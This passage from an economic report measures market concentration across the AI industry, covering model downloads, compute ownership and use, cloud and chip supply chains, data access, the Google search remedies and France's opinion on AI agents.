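In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on the site. Total downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American models in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Most of the Chinese downloads were of Alibaba's Qwen family, which had 942 million, about twice as many as Meta's Llama.

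In February 2026, people and programs downloaded Qwen models 153.6 million times and models from eight other leading developers a combined 71.2 million times. Among these nine developers, Qwen's share of downloads is 68 percent, and the HHI is between 4,794 and 5,672, depending on how the remaining downloads are split among the other eight.

Qwen is much less dominant when use is measured in tokens. Lambert and Brand's figures for open models on OpenRouter in January 2026, which cover only the ten most used, put DeepSeek first with 31 percent and the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi second with 27 percent. Small models account for much of Qwen's lead in downloads. Six of them were downloaded as many times in February as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. Download counts favour developers of small models because automated testing systems fetch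 such models repeatedly, while a company may need to download a large model only once.

Lambert and Brand acknowledge these limits but find the same trends in the other usage data. The sources do show the same shift from American to Chinese models. On OpenRouter, Chinese developers' share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8 percent to over 70 percent in 14 months. But the sources differ on the ranking of companies, which a competition authority would need.

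*Economies of Open Intelligence* used Hugging Face's own records of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025, including image and speech models. Hugging Face counted at most one download per user, per model, per day. The main analysis excluded downloads of any model more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses. By this measure, concentration among developers fell from a high level in 2021 and began to rise again in 2025.

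For models created in the study's last twelve months, Chinese organisations had 17.1 percent of downloads and American ones 15.8 percent, which supports the finding that China had moved ahead. But Qwen had only 4.6 percent. The largest "developer", with 16.4 percent, was lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models. The ranking credits each download to whoever uploaded the file. For some other analyses, the study traces each adapted model back to its original and credits that model's developer. An authority that wanted to know who controls the underlying models would do the same.

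### Model releases

Counting releases avoids the need for sales data. Akimitsu reports an HHI of about 490 for frontier models released in 2025, based on a list kept by Epoch AI. About 20 developers with equal numbers of releases would produce the same HHI.

The list has 164 models for 2025, so its definition of "frontier" covers far more than the few most capable systems. Each release counts once, regardless of how many people use it, so labs that release often or in many sizes get a larger share. Suppose ten labs release one model each, for an HHI of 1,000. If one of them releases its model in eleven sizes instead, it has 11 of the 20 releases and the HHI rises to 3,250, although customers still have the same ten suppliers.

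An index of releases is therefore a poor measure of market share. It is more useful as a rough guide to how many organisations can build a capable model, which affects how quickly rivals could respond if a leading lab raised its prices.

### Checking a published "AI market share"

These questions catch most of the problems:

1. What is the share a share of? A headline in The Information, *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, concerns startups, so Google is not in the denominator.
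2. Could buyers switch between the products in the total? If not, the total isn't a relevant market, and the share is hard to interpret.
3. Who is missing? The 69 percent that Tunguz gives for open models is a share of the tokens OpenRouter attributes to named models. If named models had 80 percent of all tokens, the open share of the whole could be anywhere from 55 to 75 percent.
4. Whose customers does the source cover, and would other customers choose differently?
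5. Do the figures cover the same period? Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It annualises 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions. Four times the company's third-quarter revenue is only $68 billion, so comparing its run rate with another lab's quarterly revenue would exaggerate its share.
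6. Do all the sellers treat partners' sales in the same way, and does any payment count twice?
7. Who gets the credit when one company adapts or resells another's model?
8. Does the result hold for more than one month? DeepSeek went from under 1 percent of Vercel's tokens to 17 percent in a single month, as Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) shows. Google fell from nearly 40 percent in April 2026 to 11 percent in July.
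9. Would a different unit change the leader, or move the HHI across a legal threshold? If so, the share should not appear without the alternative beside it.

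## Measuring who owns and who uses the computing power

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a list of the biggest owners leaves out two of the biggest users. Epoch AI estimates both ownership and use, but a concentration index calculated from one doesn't measure concentration in the other.

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak 8-bit speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit puts different chips on one scale, but the real advantage of a faster chip depends on the work it does.

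### Estimating ownership

Companies rarely disclose how many chips they own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset, therefore starts with the sellers. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate each chip designer's sales, mostly from its reported revenue and analysts' estimates of average prices.
2. Divide Nvidia's chips among the buyers.
3. Credit Google and Amazon with the chips they design for themselves, and credit Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group.
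4. Convert every chip to H100-equivalents and add up each owner's total.

Dividing Nvidia's sales among its customers takes the most judgement. Nvidia discloses that its largest customers together bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one spends. Epoch AI splits the total using outside estimates. The research firm Omdia, for example, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and Meta 224,000. Epoch AI also checks the split against customers' capital spending. If Meta had still accounted for 11 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a smaller share of Meta's capital spending than the year before. That seems unlikely during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue to about 13 percent.

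Using this method, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter of the world total and Meta about a tenth. Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data were not yet final. The estimates also omit chips smuggled into China.

These figures are enough for a rough estimate of the HHI for ownership. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together had 36 percent. If they were equal in size and every owner outside the five was tiny, the HHI would be about 1,160. If one of the three was as large as Google and another had the rest of the 36 percent, it would be about 1,470. Dividing the remaining 29 percent among five equal owners would add only about 170. So the HHI is probably below the American threshold of 1,800, even though five companies own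 most AI compute.

Epoch AI gives each unknown, such as an average price or Microsoft's share of sales, a range of plausible values. A computer picks a value from each range, calculates the size of the fleets and repeats this many times. The headline figure is the median result, and the 90 percent range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

We can sometimes tell which of two buyers has more chips even when their estimated ranges overlap. Suppose Nvidia sold between 8 million and 12 million chips, of which buyer A bought 20 percent and buyer B bought 15 percent. A then has between 1.6 million and 2.4 million chips and B has between 1.2 million and 1.8 million, but A has more than B whatever the total was. An error in Nvidia's total sales would also distort a concentration index less than an error in how those sales were divided among buyers, because the index uses only shares.

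### Estimating use

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers the compute that five American labs use for research, training and inference. The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Given the likely mix of chips, that capacity corresponds to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reached a similar figure using plausible hourly prices and the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025.

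The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. An internal memo at OpenAI, its main rival, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about 70 percent of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly just over 40 percent of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year.

For Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, the main problem is working out how the parent company divides its chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers but also runs Gemini for companies. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), these two labs have the widest error ranges of the five. The last two columns are calculated from that source's median estimates.

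| Lab | Compute, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Share of the five (percent) | Share of 16 million (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 | 28.4 | 10.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 | 25.8 | 9.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 | 19.4 | 7.4 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
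| **HHI** | | | **about 2,220** | **about 325** |

### The same fleets with two denominators

The five labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If that is the whole market, the HHI is about 2,220, which is highly concentrated by the US standard. If the market includes all of the H100-equivalents operating worldwide, which Epoch AI estimates at 16 million, the HHI is about 325.

The higher figure, 2,220, is less alarming than it looks, because the HHI for five labs can't fall below 2,000, its value when all five are the same size, and so always exceeds 1,800. An index of 2,220 is equivalent to 4.5 labs of equal size, which means the five were fairly evenly matched. This is the right figure for asking whether one leading American lab could train on a scale the others can't approach. At the end of 2025, none had that kind of lead. This conclusion holds reasonably well across the error ranges.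 Moving DeepMind to the top of its range, with the others at their medians, raises the index only to about 2,450.

The figure of 325 is more useful for judging whether the leading labs were using most of the world's compute. They were not, since others used about 62 percent of it. That compute ran open-weight models, smaller labs' models, recommendation systems and much else, and in principle a new lab could have outbid some of those users. The figure is a lower bound because it treats all other users as tiny, but if they were all as large as SpaceXAI, the index would still be only about 560. An authority would probably combine DeepMind with the rest of Google, and Meta's lab with the rest of Meta, because each parent company decides how to divide its compute. That would raise the index somewhat.

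The denominator of 16 million is an estimate. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI assumes a three-month delay in its main case. With a six-month delay, only about 12 million were running, and the HHI rises to about 580. The HHI falls to about 210 if there is no delay.

Both indices measure concentration among users of compute, most of which buy it or are divisions of companies that own it. Neither index can show whether the sellers of compute have market power.

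The labs' share of the total has probably risen since. Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposed that the two labs started with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadrupled their fleets every year while the world total tripled. At those rates, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. Shares calculated with the two denominators would then be much closer.

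### Owning, renting and operating

In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its larger neighbour, Colossus 2. SpaceX acquired the site along with xAI, a competitor of Anthropic now called SpaceXAI.

The Colossus 1 rental changes an index of use but not an index of ownership, because SpaceX still owns the chips. If the rental had been in effect at the end of 2025, Anthropic's share of the five labs' compute would have been 24 percent instead of 19, and SpaceXAI's would have been 5 percent instead of 10. The HHI would have risen from about 2,220 to about 2,360.

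Use is the better measure of which lab can train a large model this year. Ownership matters more when the lease ends, because SpaceX can then take the chips back, raise the rent or find another tenant. The lease gives SpaceX some influence over a competitor even though SpaceX owns no stake in that company.

Operating the chips is a separate role from owning or using them. A company that runs a data centre controls its power, network and physical access, so it may be able to stop a customer's work even during the lease. In an ordinary cloud contract, the operator also rents the chips to the customer. But there can be an intermediary. Microsoft, for example, rents some data-centre capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers.

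A cloud operator can also run a lab's model itself. When a company uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure cloud, Microsoft runs the model on compute it controls, and OpenAI gets part of the revenue. Epoch AI's compute total for OpenAI probably leaves this compute out, and whether it should count is debatable, since OpenAI doesn't control how Microsoft operates it. Including it would increase OpenAI's total by around 25 percent, and a similar adjustment would increase Anthropic's by about as much. An authority should include this compute when measuring how widely people use a lab's models, but not when measuring how much compute the lab could redirect to training.

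### When a moderate share is enough

Even a company with only a quarter of the computing capacity may be hard for customers to avoid if the rest is nearly all in use. Electricity regulators know this problem well, because power is hard to store and most customers can't quickly cut their use when the price jumps. On a hot afternoon, a generating company with a modest share can set its own price if the other companies can't meet demand without it.

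Regulators call a supplier pivotal if demand can't be met without it. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission screens for pivotal suppliers when it decides whether a power company may sell at market prices. A common version of the test compares everyone else's capacity with demand:

residual supply index = (total capacity − the supplier's capacity) / demand

A supplier is pivotal if the other suppliers' capacity divided by total demand is below 1. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, demand is 90, and one company owns 25, about the same share as Google. The other owners have 75, and 75 / 90 is 0.83, so the company is pivotal. If demand were only 70, the result would be 1.07 and customers could manage without it.

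A supplier is pivotal when its share of capacity is larger than the share standing idle. The HHI doesn't measure idle capacity. Ten owners of equal size have an HHI of 1,000, well below the American threshold of 1,800, but if demand is at 95 percent of capacity, each is pivotal.

The 90 percent in this example is an illustration, not an estimate of demand for AI compute. There is good evidence that compute was scarce in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent that year, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the likely causes. Anthropic was also willing to lease compute from a rival, SpaceX, for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. But neither fact shows how much capacity was idle.

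The test also needs some changes before anyone applies it to AI. Demand for compute is more flexible than demand for electricity, since a training run can wait until next month and a hospital's power can't. An owner may also be unable to withhold capacity it has promised under long contracts. And Google needs many of its chips for its own products. If it withheld only the half that goes to its cloud business, the other 87.5 units would still fall short of demand at 90, but the ratio would be 0.97 instead of 0.83, and a small increase in capacity elsewhere would reverse the result.

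### The sellers of cloud computing

Akimitsu puts the worldwide HHI for cloud infrastructure at 1,410, and the three largest providers receive 63 percent of revenue. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) defined markets more narrowly and found more concentration. It separated basic infrastructure, such as processing and storage, from platform services, which customers use to build and run applications, and it counted sales in the UK and the European Economic Area.

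In infrastructure, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had between 30 and 40 percent of the market in 2024, and Google had between 5 and 10 percent. These three firms alone contributed between 1,825 and 3,300 to the HHI, so the market was highly concentrated by the American standard even at the bottom of that range. In platform services, the same three firms contributed between 525 and 1,400.

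The CMA found, in addition to its evidence on market shares, that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital, which is closer to direct evidence of market power. Fewer than 1 percent of customers changed provider each year. One reason was that providers charge customers egress fees for moving data out. Another was that each provider's services work differently, so a customer has to rebuild software and retrain staff to leave. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and the CMA calculated that prices 5 percent above the competitive level would cost them about £500 million a year.

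These findings apply only partly to AI labs. The CMA concluded that rented AI chips and ordinary cloud infrastructure are not substitutes, and that the few customers for AI chips were mainly model developers. A concentration index for AI compute would therefore need separate market shares. Labs also seem less tied to one provider than the average cloud customer. In 2026, Anthropic was renting from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX. The CMA judged in July 2025 that providers other than Microsoft, AWS and Google were significantly weaker in AI compute, but this may already be out of date.

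The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board prioritise investigations into whether Microsoft and AWS have strategic market status in cloud services. Under a British law on digital markets, this status lets the CMA impose conduct rules on a specific company. In March 2026, the board decided against prioritising the investigations. It accepted non-binding commitments on egress fees and on making the two clouds work with others, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments launches Microsoft investigation*. The board cited changes the two companies had made since the inquiry, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*.

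The first progress check came on 16 October 2026. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that both companies had dropped fees for customers moving their data to another provider and had begun connecting their data centres directly to those of rivals, starting with Google's. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage user logins across clouds and to move systems between providers. In November it asked cloud developers for evidence on both subjects (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). It plans another update in spring 2027. *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the CMA has not ruled out a full investigation.

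The CMA has gone further on Microsoft's business software, including Windows and Office. On the same day in October, it proposed strategic market status for Microsoft in that software, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. This matters for the cloud because the inquiry found that Microsoft sometimes charged AWS and Google more for its software than it charged some of its own cloud customers.

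### Chips, memory and minerals

Akimitsu continues the measurement upstream, with these results for 2025 or the nearest available year:

| Stage | Largest share | HHI | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63 percent (top three) | 1,410 | Firms |
| Chip-design software | 74 percent (top three) | 2,030 | Firms |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57 percent | 4,174 | Firms |
| Advanced packaging | 90 percent (TSMC) | 8,100 | Firms |
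| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100 percent (ASML) | about 10,000 | Firms |
| Graphite processing | 93 percent (China) | 8,649 | Countries |
| Gallium production | 99 percent (China) | 9,804 | Countries |

The overall pattern is convincing, but the steepness of the rise partly depends on how Akimitsu defines the markets. Cloud infrastructure is a broad category that includes much more than AI, while extreme-ultraviolet lithography is a single type of machine that only ASML makes. Using a broad cloud market should make the rise look larger than it is, because a lower figure for cloud widens the gap with the stages upstream. Akimitsu argues the opposite. On the CMA's narrower definition, cloud infrastructure is already above 1,800, which would still leave it far below packaging or lithography.

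The mineral figures count countries instead of firms. The gallium index counts China as one seller, even if many Chinese companies compete to produce gallium. This is useful for assessing the risk of export controls, since a government can restrict all its producers at once, but it is a poor measure of whether those producers could raise their prices.

The market-share figures also vary in quality. Akimitsu labels each one by how directly it was measured. Official statistics support the gallium figure, while the cloud figure uses revenue in place of installed compute. The memory and packaging figures come from market-research firms, whose estimates can change from quarter to quarter. Small errors would not change the conclusion for packaging, because TSMC's share would have to be about 42 percent, rather than 90 percent, for its square alone to fall below 1,800.

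Nvidia's share is harder to establish. Akimitsu reports that a single firm, evidently Nvidia, supplies about 86 percent of AI chips, but credits the figure to a 2021 study in one place and to analysts' estimates in another. If it is right, the HHI is at least 7,396. But 86 percent can't be Nvidia's share of all the AI compute that Epoch AI counts. Google owned about 5 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and it bought only about 9 percent of Nvidia's chips, so it must have designed most of its chips itself. Even if Google and Nvidia had been the only suppliers, Nvidia's share could not have exceeded about 82 percent. The higher figure may exclude chips that Google and Amazon make for their own data centres. An antitrust authority would have to decide whether those chips belong in the market, since buyers can rent them through the cloud but have seldom been able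 to buy them.

A high index threatens prices more for some of these inputs than for others because, as Akimitsu shows, a rise in an input's price passes through in proportion to that input's share of the final cost. Akimitsu cites Epoch AI's figure that servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre. A 10 percent rise in server prices would therefore make the data centre 6 percent more expensive, so Nvidia's prices matter to everyone who uses AI.

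Gallium is a small part of a chip's cost, so losing the supply is a greater danger than a higher price. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply.

China's position in gallium depends on processing plants, not on rare deposits. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western companies refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. One study that Akimitsu cites estimated that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production if refiners installed extraction equipment.

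## Measuring control of data and of access to users

A chip can't train two labs' models at the same time, so shares of compute add up to 100 percent. But several labs can train on the same data, so their shares of data can add up to more. Reddit, for example, licenses the same posts to Google and OpenAI. If those posts were the only data in the market, both labs would have a 100 percent share and the HHI would be 20,000, twice its normal maximum.

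A share also gives every unit of data equal weight, but the value of new data depends on what a company already holds. Another million searches for the weather would barely improve a search engine. Google trained RankEmbed, a model that ranks web pages, on a hundredth of the data it had used for earlier ranking models and got better results, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the US government's search case against the company. An index based on the quantity of data would have shown a 99 percent decline despite the improvement.

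The last problem is that companies rarely sell their most useful data. Google keeps its search logs for itself, so they have no price and bring in no separate revenue from which an authority could calculate market shares.

### What to measure instead

A more useful measure is the data a company has that its rivals lack. One analysis in the search case covered 3.7 million distinct phrases that people typed into Google or Microsoft's Bing during one week. Of these, 93 percent were typed only into Google, 4.8 percent only into Bing, and about 2 percent into both. Rare queries dominate such a count because they make up 90 percent of Google's distinct queries, though about a third of its traffic. Extra data also help most with rare queries.

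An authority can list each lab's data licences and check whether the owner may sell to anyone else, for how long, and whether similar data exist elsewhere. Reddit's licences give neither Google nor OpenAI control of the posts, though both have an advantage over a lab that can't afford a licence. Permission to copy websites works like a free licence. The plaintiffs in the search case argued that some publishers allow Google's crawler, the program that copies web pages, but block rivals' crawlers. The court found little evidence of how often this happens.

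Data from a company's own services are harder to replace. The relevant facts are how many records the company holds, how many of those no rival has, and how quickly new ones arrive. Google's Navboost system draws on 13 months of queries and clicks. Bing would need 17.5 years to collect as many, so Google gathers them about 16 times as fast.

Feedback is the part of these data that records how people react to an answer. A search engine can record which link a person clicks and how soon the person comes back. A chatbot company can see ratings, rephrased questions and, in a coding tool, whether the programmer keeps the code. The number of daily requests is only a rough measure of feedback, because many users leave without indicating whether the answer was right.

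The cost of substitute data comes closest to measuring market power, because it shows how easily a rival could catch up. This cost varies a lot between types of data. Labs train their base models mostly on text from the open web, which others can also collect. Perplexity, which makes an AI search product, adapts models from Meta and DeepSeek instead of training its own base model. Companies can also pay people to judge answers, as Google did for part of RankEmbed's training data.

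Current information from the web is harder to replace. A chatbot often looks up web pages before it answers, a process called grounding, and poor search results lead to poor answers. Quality problems with outside search providers led OpenAI to build its own index of the web. OpenAI also asked Google to supply search results for grounding, but Google declined. A witness from DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, testified that access to Google's data would probably save the company years of work.

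### Does more use make a better model?

Many arguments about data rely on a feedback loop in which more users produce more data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. The strength of this loop depends on how much the data improve the product and how strongly users respond to the improvement.

Suppose 10 percent more data makes a product 1 percent better, and that improvement attracts 0.5 percent more users. A lab that gains 10 percent more users, and so 10 percent more data, then gains another 0.5 percent from the feedback loop, then 0.025 percent, and so on. The total is about 10.5 percent, so the loop adds little to the original gain. Growth would continue without limit only if each round brought at least as large a gain as the one before.

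In search, the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that the loop was powerful and that Google's exclusive deals had strengthened it. Learning from user feedback was "perhaps the central way that web ranking has improved for 15 years", according to an internal Google document. The best evidence on the other side is a study by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, which the court discusses. They estimated that access to Google's data would modestly raise the rate at which Bing's users click on a result, from 23.5 to 24.8 percent, and that users would respond weakly to the improvement, shifting Bing's market share by only about 1 percent.

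But the study covered searches on desktop computers, where Bing is already the default in some browsers and close to Google in quality. The court thought the effect could be larger on phones, where Bing had 1.3 percent of queries.

The evidence for a similar loop in AI models is much weaker. Google considered using clicks and queries to train its base Gemini models and decided the benefit did not justify the cost. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said their companies did not use such data for base models either. Google did use some search data to adapt Gemini for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, but the plaintiffs never established what those data were or how much they helped.

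OpenAI's large lead in chatbot use had evidently not given it a lasting lead in quality. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and the Gemini app 140 million, a ratio of almost nine to one. In search, Google had about nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined, and the court considered its resulting lead in quality insurmountable. But the court found that AI companies kept overtaking one another in quality. An expert for Google testified that Grok and DeepSeek had entered the top ten models although they might not have existed six months earlier.

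That evidence dates from the spring of 2025 and mostly concerns chatbots that answer questions. Agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, may produce more useful feedback because their logs can show whether the task succeeded. In *AI agents*, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, lists usage data among the advantages of large integrated companies but notes that data are less of a barrier for specialised agents.

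The authority also describes how data can protect a company from competition without improving its model. An agent that remembers a user's past requests can give that user better answers, so a user who switches to a new agent has to start again. This protection depends on each user's history rather than the company's total data, so the relevant measure is how much of that history the user can take to a competitor.

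### Defaults, pre-installation and bundling

A lab with a good model still has to reach users, and an authority can measure several facts about how it does so:

- **Default placements.** Which product responds if the user has never chosen one, and how much use comes that way? Google's search contracts covered default placements that carried half of all US queries. Another 20 percent reached Google through copies of its Chrome browser that users had downloaded themselves.
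- **Pre-installation.** Which apps come with a new device, where are they, and which button or spoken phrase opens them? Under a contract that began in January 2025, Google pays Samsung for devices on which the side key and a spoken phrase open Gemini. Motorola agreed to pre-install Perplexity, but not on the home screen and without a phrase to open it.
- **Bundling.** Can a customer buy the office software or operating system without the AI product, and how much cheaper is it? How many of the people who receive the AI product use it? Counting everyone whose subscription includes Microsoft's Copilot would exaggerate its reach.
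- **Reach of each channel.** What share of a product's users come through phones, browsers, office software, messaging apps or its own website?
- **Switching.** How many people change the default, and do they stay with their new choice?

People may keep a default because they prefer it, so to measure the power of the placement, an authority has to count the people who keep the default and estimate how many of them would have chosen the product anyway. Suppose an assistant is the default on 70 percent of phones, and 80 percent of those phones' owners use it. On otherwise similar phones where it is not the default, 50 percent of owners use it. People who use the assistant on phones where it is the default are then 56 percent of all phone owners (0.7 × 80), but the placement adds only 21 percentage points to the assistant's use (0.7 × (80 − 50)).

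Switching figures can also measure the wrong choice. PPC Land's *EU forces 90% dominant Google to share its search data* cites a University of Antwerp analysis which found that European rules had moved about six million people to the Firefox browser, while Google kept about 90 percent of the search market. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, has a distribution contract with Google, so a person can leave Chrome and still use Google's search engine.

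Default placement had not determined which chatbot led the market by early 2025. ChatGPT was far ahead of Gemini even though Google had Android and OpenAI had no phone operating system. The Gemini app's growth since then might be due to better distribution, but Google also released better models over that period, and we can't separate the two effects using total user numbers.

Developers have their own distribution channels, and revenue can be a poor measure of those channels' importance. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports that the US Department of Justice is inquiring into Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The price is about 86 times the site's annual revenue of $150 million. One concern is that Nvidia could steer developers towards its own chips.

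### The search case against Google

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. Google had paid phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers billions of dollars to make its search engine the exclusive default. No witness at the trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did.

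The US District Court for the District of Columbia's decision of 2 September 2025 covered AI products, despite Google's objection that they were outside the markets in which the court had found a monopoly. Google had already conceded that the court could restrict how it distributed the Gemini app. The court also found that chatbots perform some of the functions of a search engine. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots.

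The court relied on a precedent from the Microsoft case of the early 2000s, under which a remedy can cover a new technology that works similarly to the products in the original case and has a reasonable chance of weakening the monopoly. The plaintiffs therefore did not have to prove that chatbots and search engines belong in one market. The rule is sensible for a fast-moving industry because a challenger may need protection before enough customers have switched to satisfy the hypothetical monopolist test.

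The decision bars Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. Google can't make installing any of these a condition of licensing its app store to a phone maker, and it can't make payments for one of them depend on the placement of another. It also can't tie payments to keeping a product in place for more than one year.

The court still allows Google to pay for default placement. It feared that a ban would badly hurt the companies that receive the money, and it hoped that AI companies could now compete for the same deals. It said it would reconsider if competition did not recover. Google also keeps Chrome, which the plaintiffs had wanted it to sell.

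On data, the court went through Google's holdings one at a time. It asked whether each dataset came from the illegal contracts and whether sharing it would help competition:

| Data | What Google must do | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of pages in the search index, with basic facts about them | Share once | Rivals can use the snapshot to build their own index |
| Log of queries, clicks and other reactions to results | Share at least twice | The exclusive contracts helped Google collect far more than its rivals |
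| Queries and clicks used to train RankEmbed | Share at least twice | They improved Google's answers to rare queries |
| Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things | Nothing | The facts come mainly from outside suppliers, not from users' searches |
| User data used to train Gemini models | Nothing | The plaintiffs did not show that these data gave Google better AI answers |

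Google has to hand over the raw data but not the models it built from them. AI companies can qualify for the data if they plan to compete in or with search, meet security standards and accept audits. They can also license Google's search results for five years (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*), but they may not train language models on those results (Winston & Strawn, *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*).

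This dataset-by-dataset approach is better than any single measure of Google's "share of data". It led the court to treat two of Google's largest collections differently. The Knowledge Graph has 500 billion connections between its entries, but its size alone did not justify sharing it.

The court's final judgment, issued in December 2025, lasts six years. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) says that the limits on contracts took effect on 3 February 2026. Data sharing has taken longer because a technical committee has to help set privacy and security safeguards, which Google then has six months to put in place. In May, the plaintiffs expected rivals to get access in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest.

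The two sides have since argued about how the committee should work. According to May (2026), *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*, the judge said in June that Google deserved more information about the committee. In late October, Google complained that measures the enforcers had proposed went beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

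An appeal could change or end all of this. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly finding, arguing that it won its position through "competition on the merits" (quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The enforcers want stronger remedies, and the states in the case are asking for a ban on payments for default placement, as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports. Both sides asked the court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

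### The French opinion on AI agents

France's Autorité de la concurrence looked at the same issues without accusing any company of breaking the law. Its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), which followed an inquiry of about six months, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had more than 84 percent of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. The figure appears to be a share of users. The HHI would then be at least 2,352, its value if the three companies were equal in size and all others were tiny, so the market would be highly concentrated by the American standard.

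The Autorité de la concurrence found it easier to enter the market for AI agents than to grow in it. A new company can build an agent on someone else's model, including an open-weight one. But it then has to find users, get good data and pay for inference, which costs more for an agent because each task takes several steps. Large companies can put their agents in operating systems, browsers, office software and messaging apps that people already use.

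The market shares only partly support this account. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the three leaders, though neither owns a widely used operating system or office suite. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them, despite their many existing customers. Integration has so far not been enough to win a large share, but it may matter more as agents come to rely on access to a user's email, calendar and files.

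The authority was also concerned about how AI agents could affect the businesses that sell through them. Less than 5 percent of traffic to online shops came from agents, but the authority thought this could reach 20 to 25 percent by 2030. A shop that sells through an agent loses data on how its customers browse, and the company that runs the agent gains control of both that data and access to users. That company could favour its own services or its advertisers when it recommends products. Integrated companies could also block outside agents from their services, a concern behind the European Commission's recent action against Meta over WhatsApp.

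The authority made six recommendations. It wants governments to use existing law fully before they add new rules, and to make any new rules at EU level. It wants competition authorities to watch large companies' investments in competing agent developers, check whether users can really choose an agent other than the built-in one, and examine how agents rank what they recommend. It asked the Commission to consider bringing the marketplaces that distribute AI models under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large platforms. It also recommended helping users compare products, letting them move their data between agents, and developing standards for AI shopping through an open process.

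### What outsiders could track

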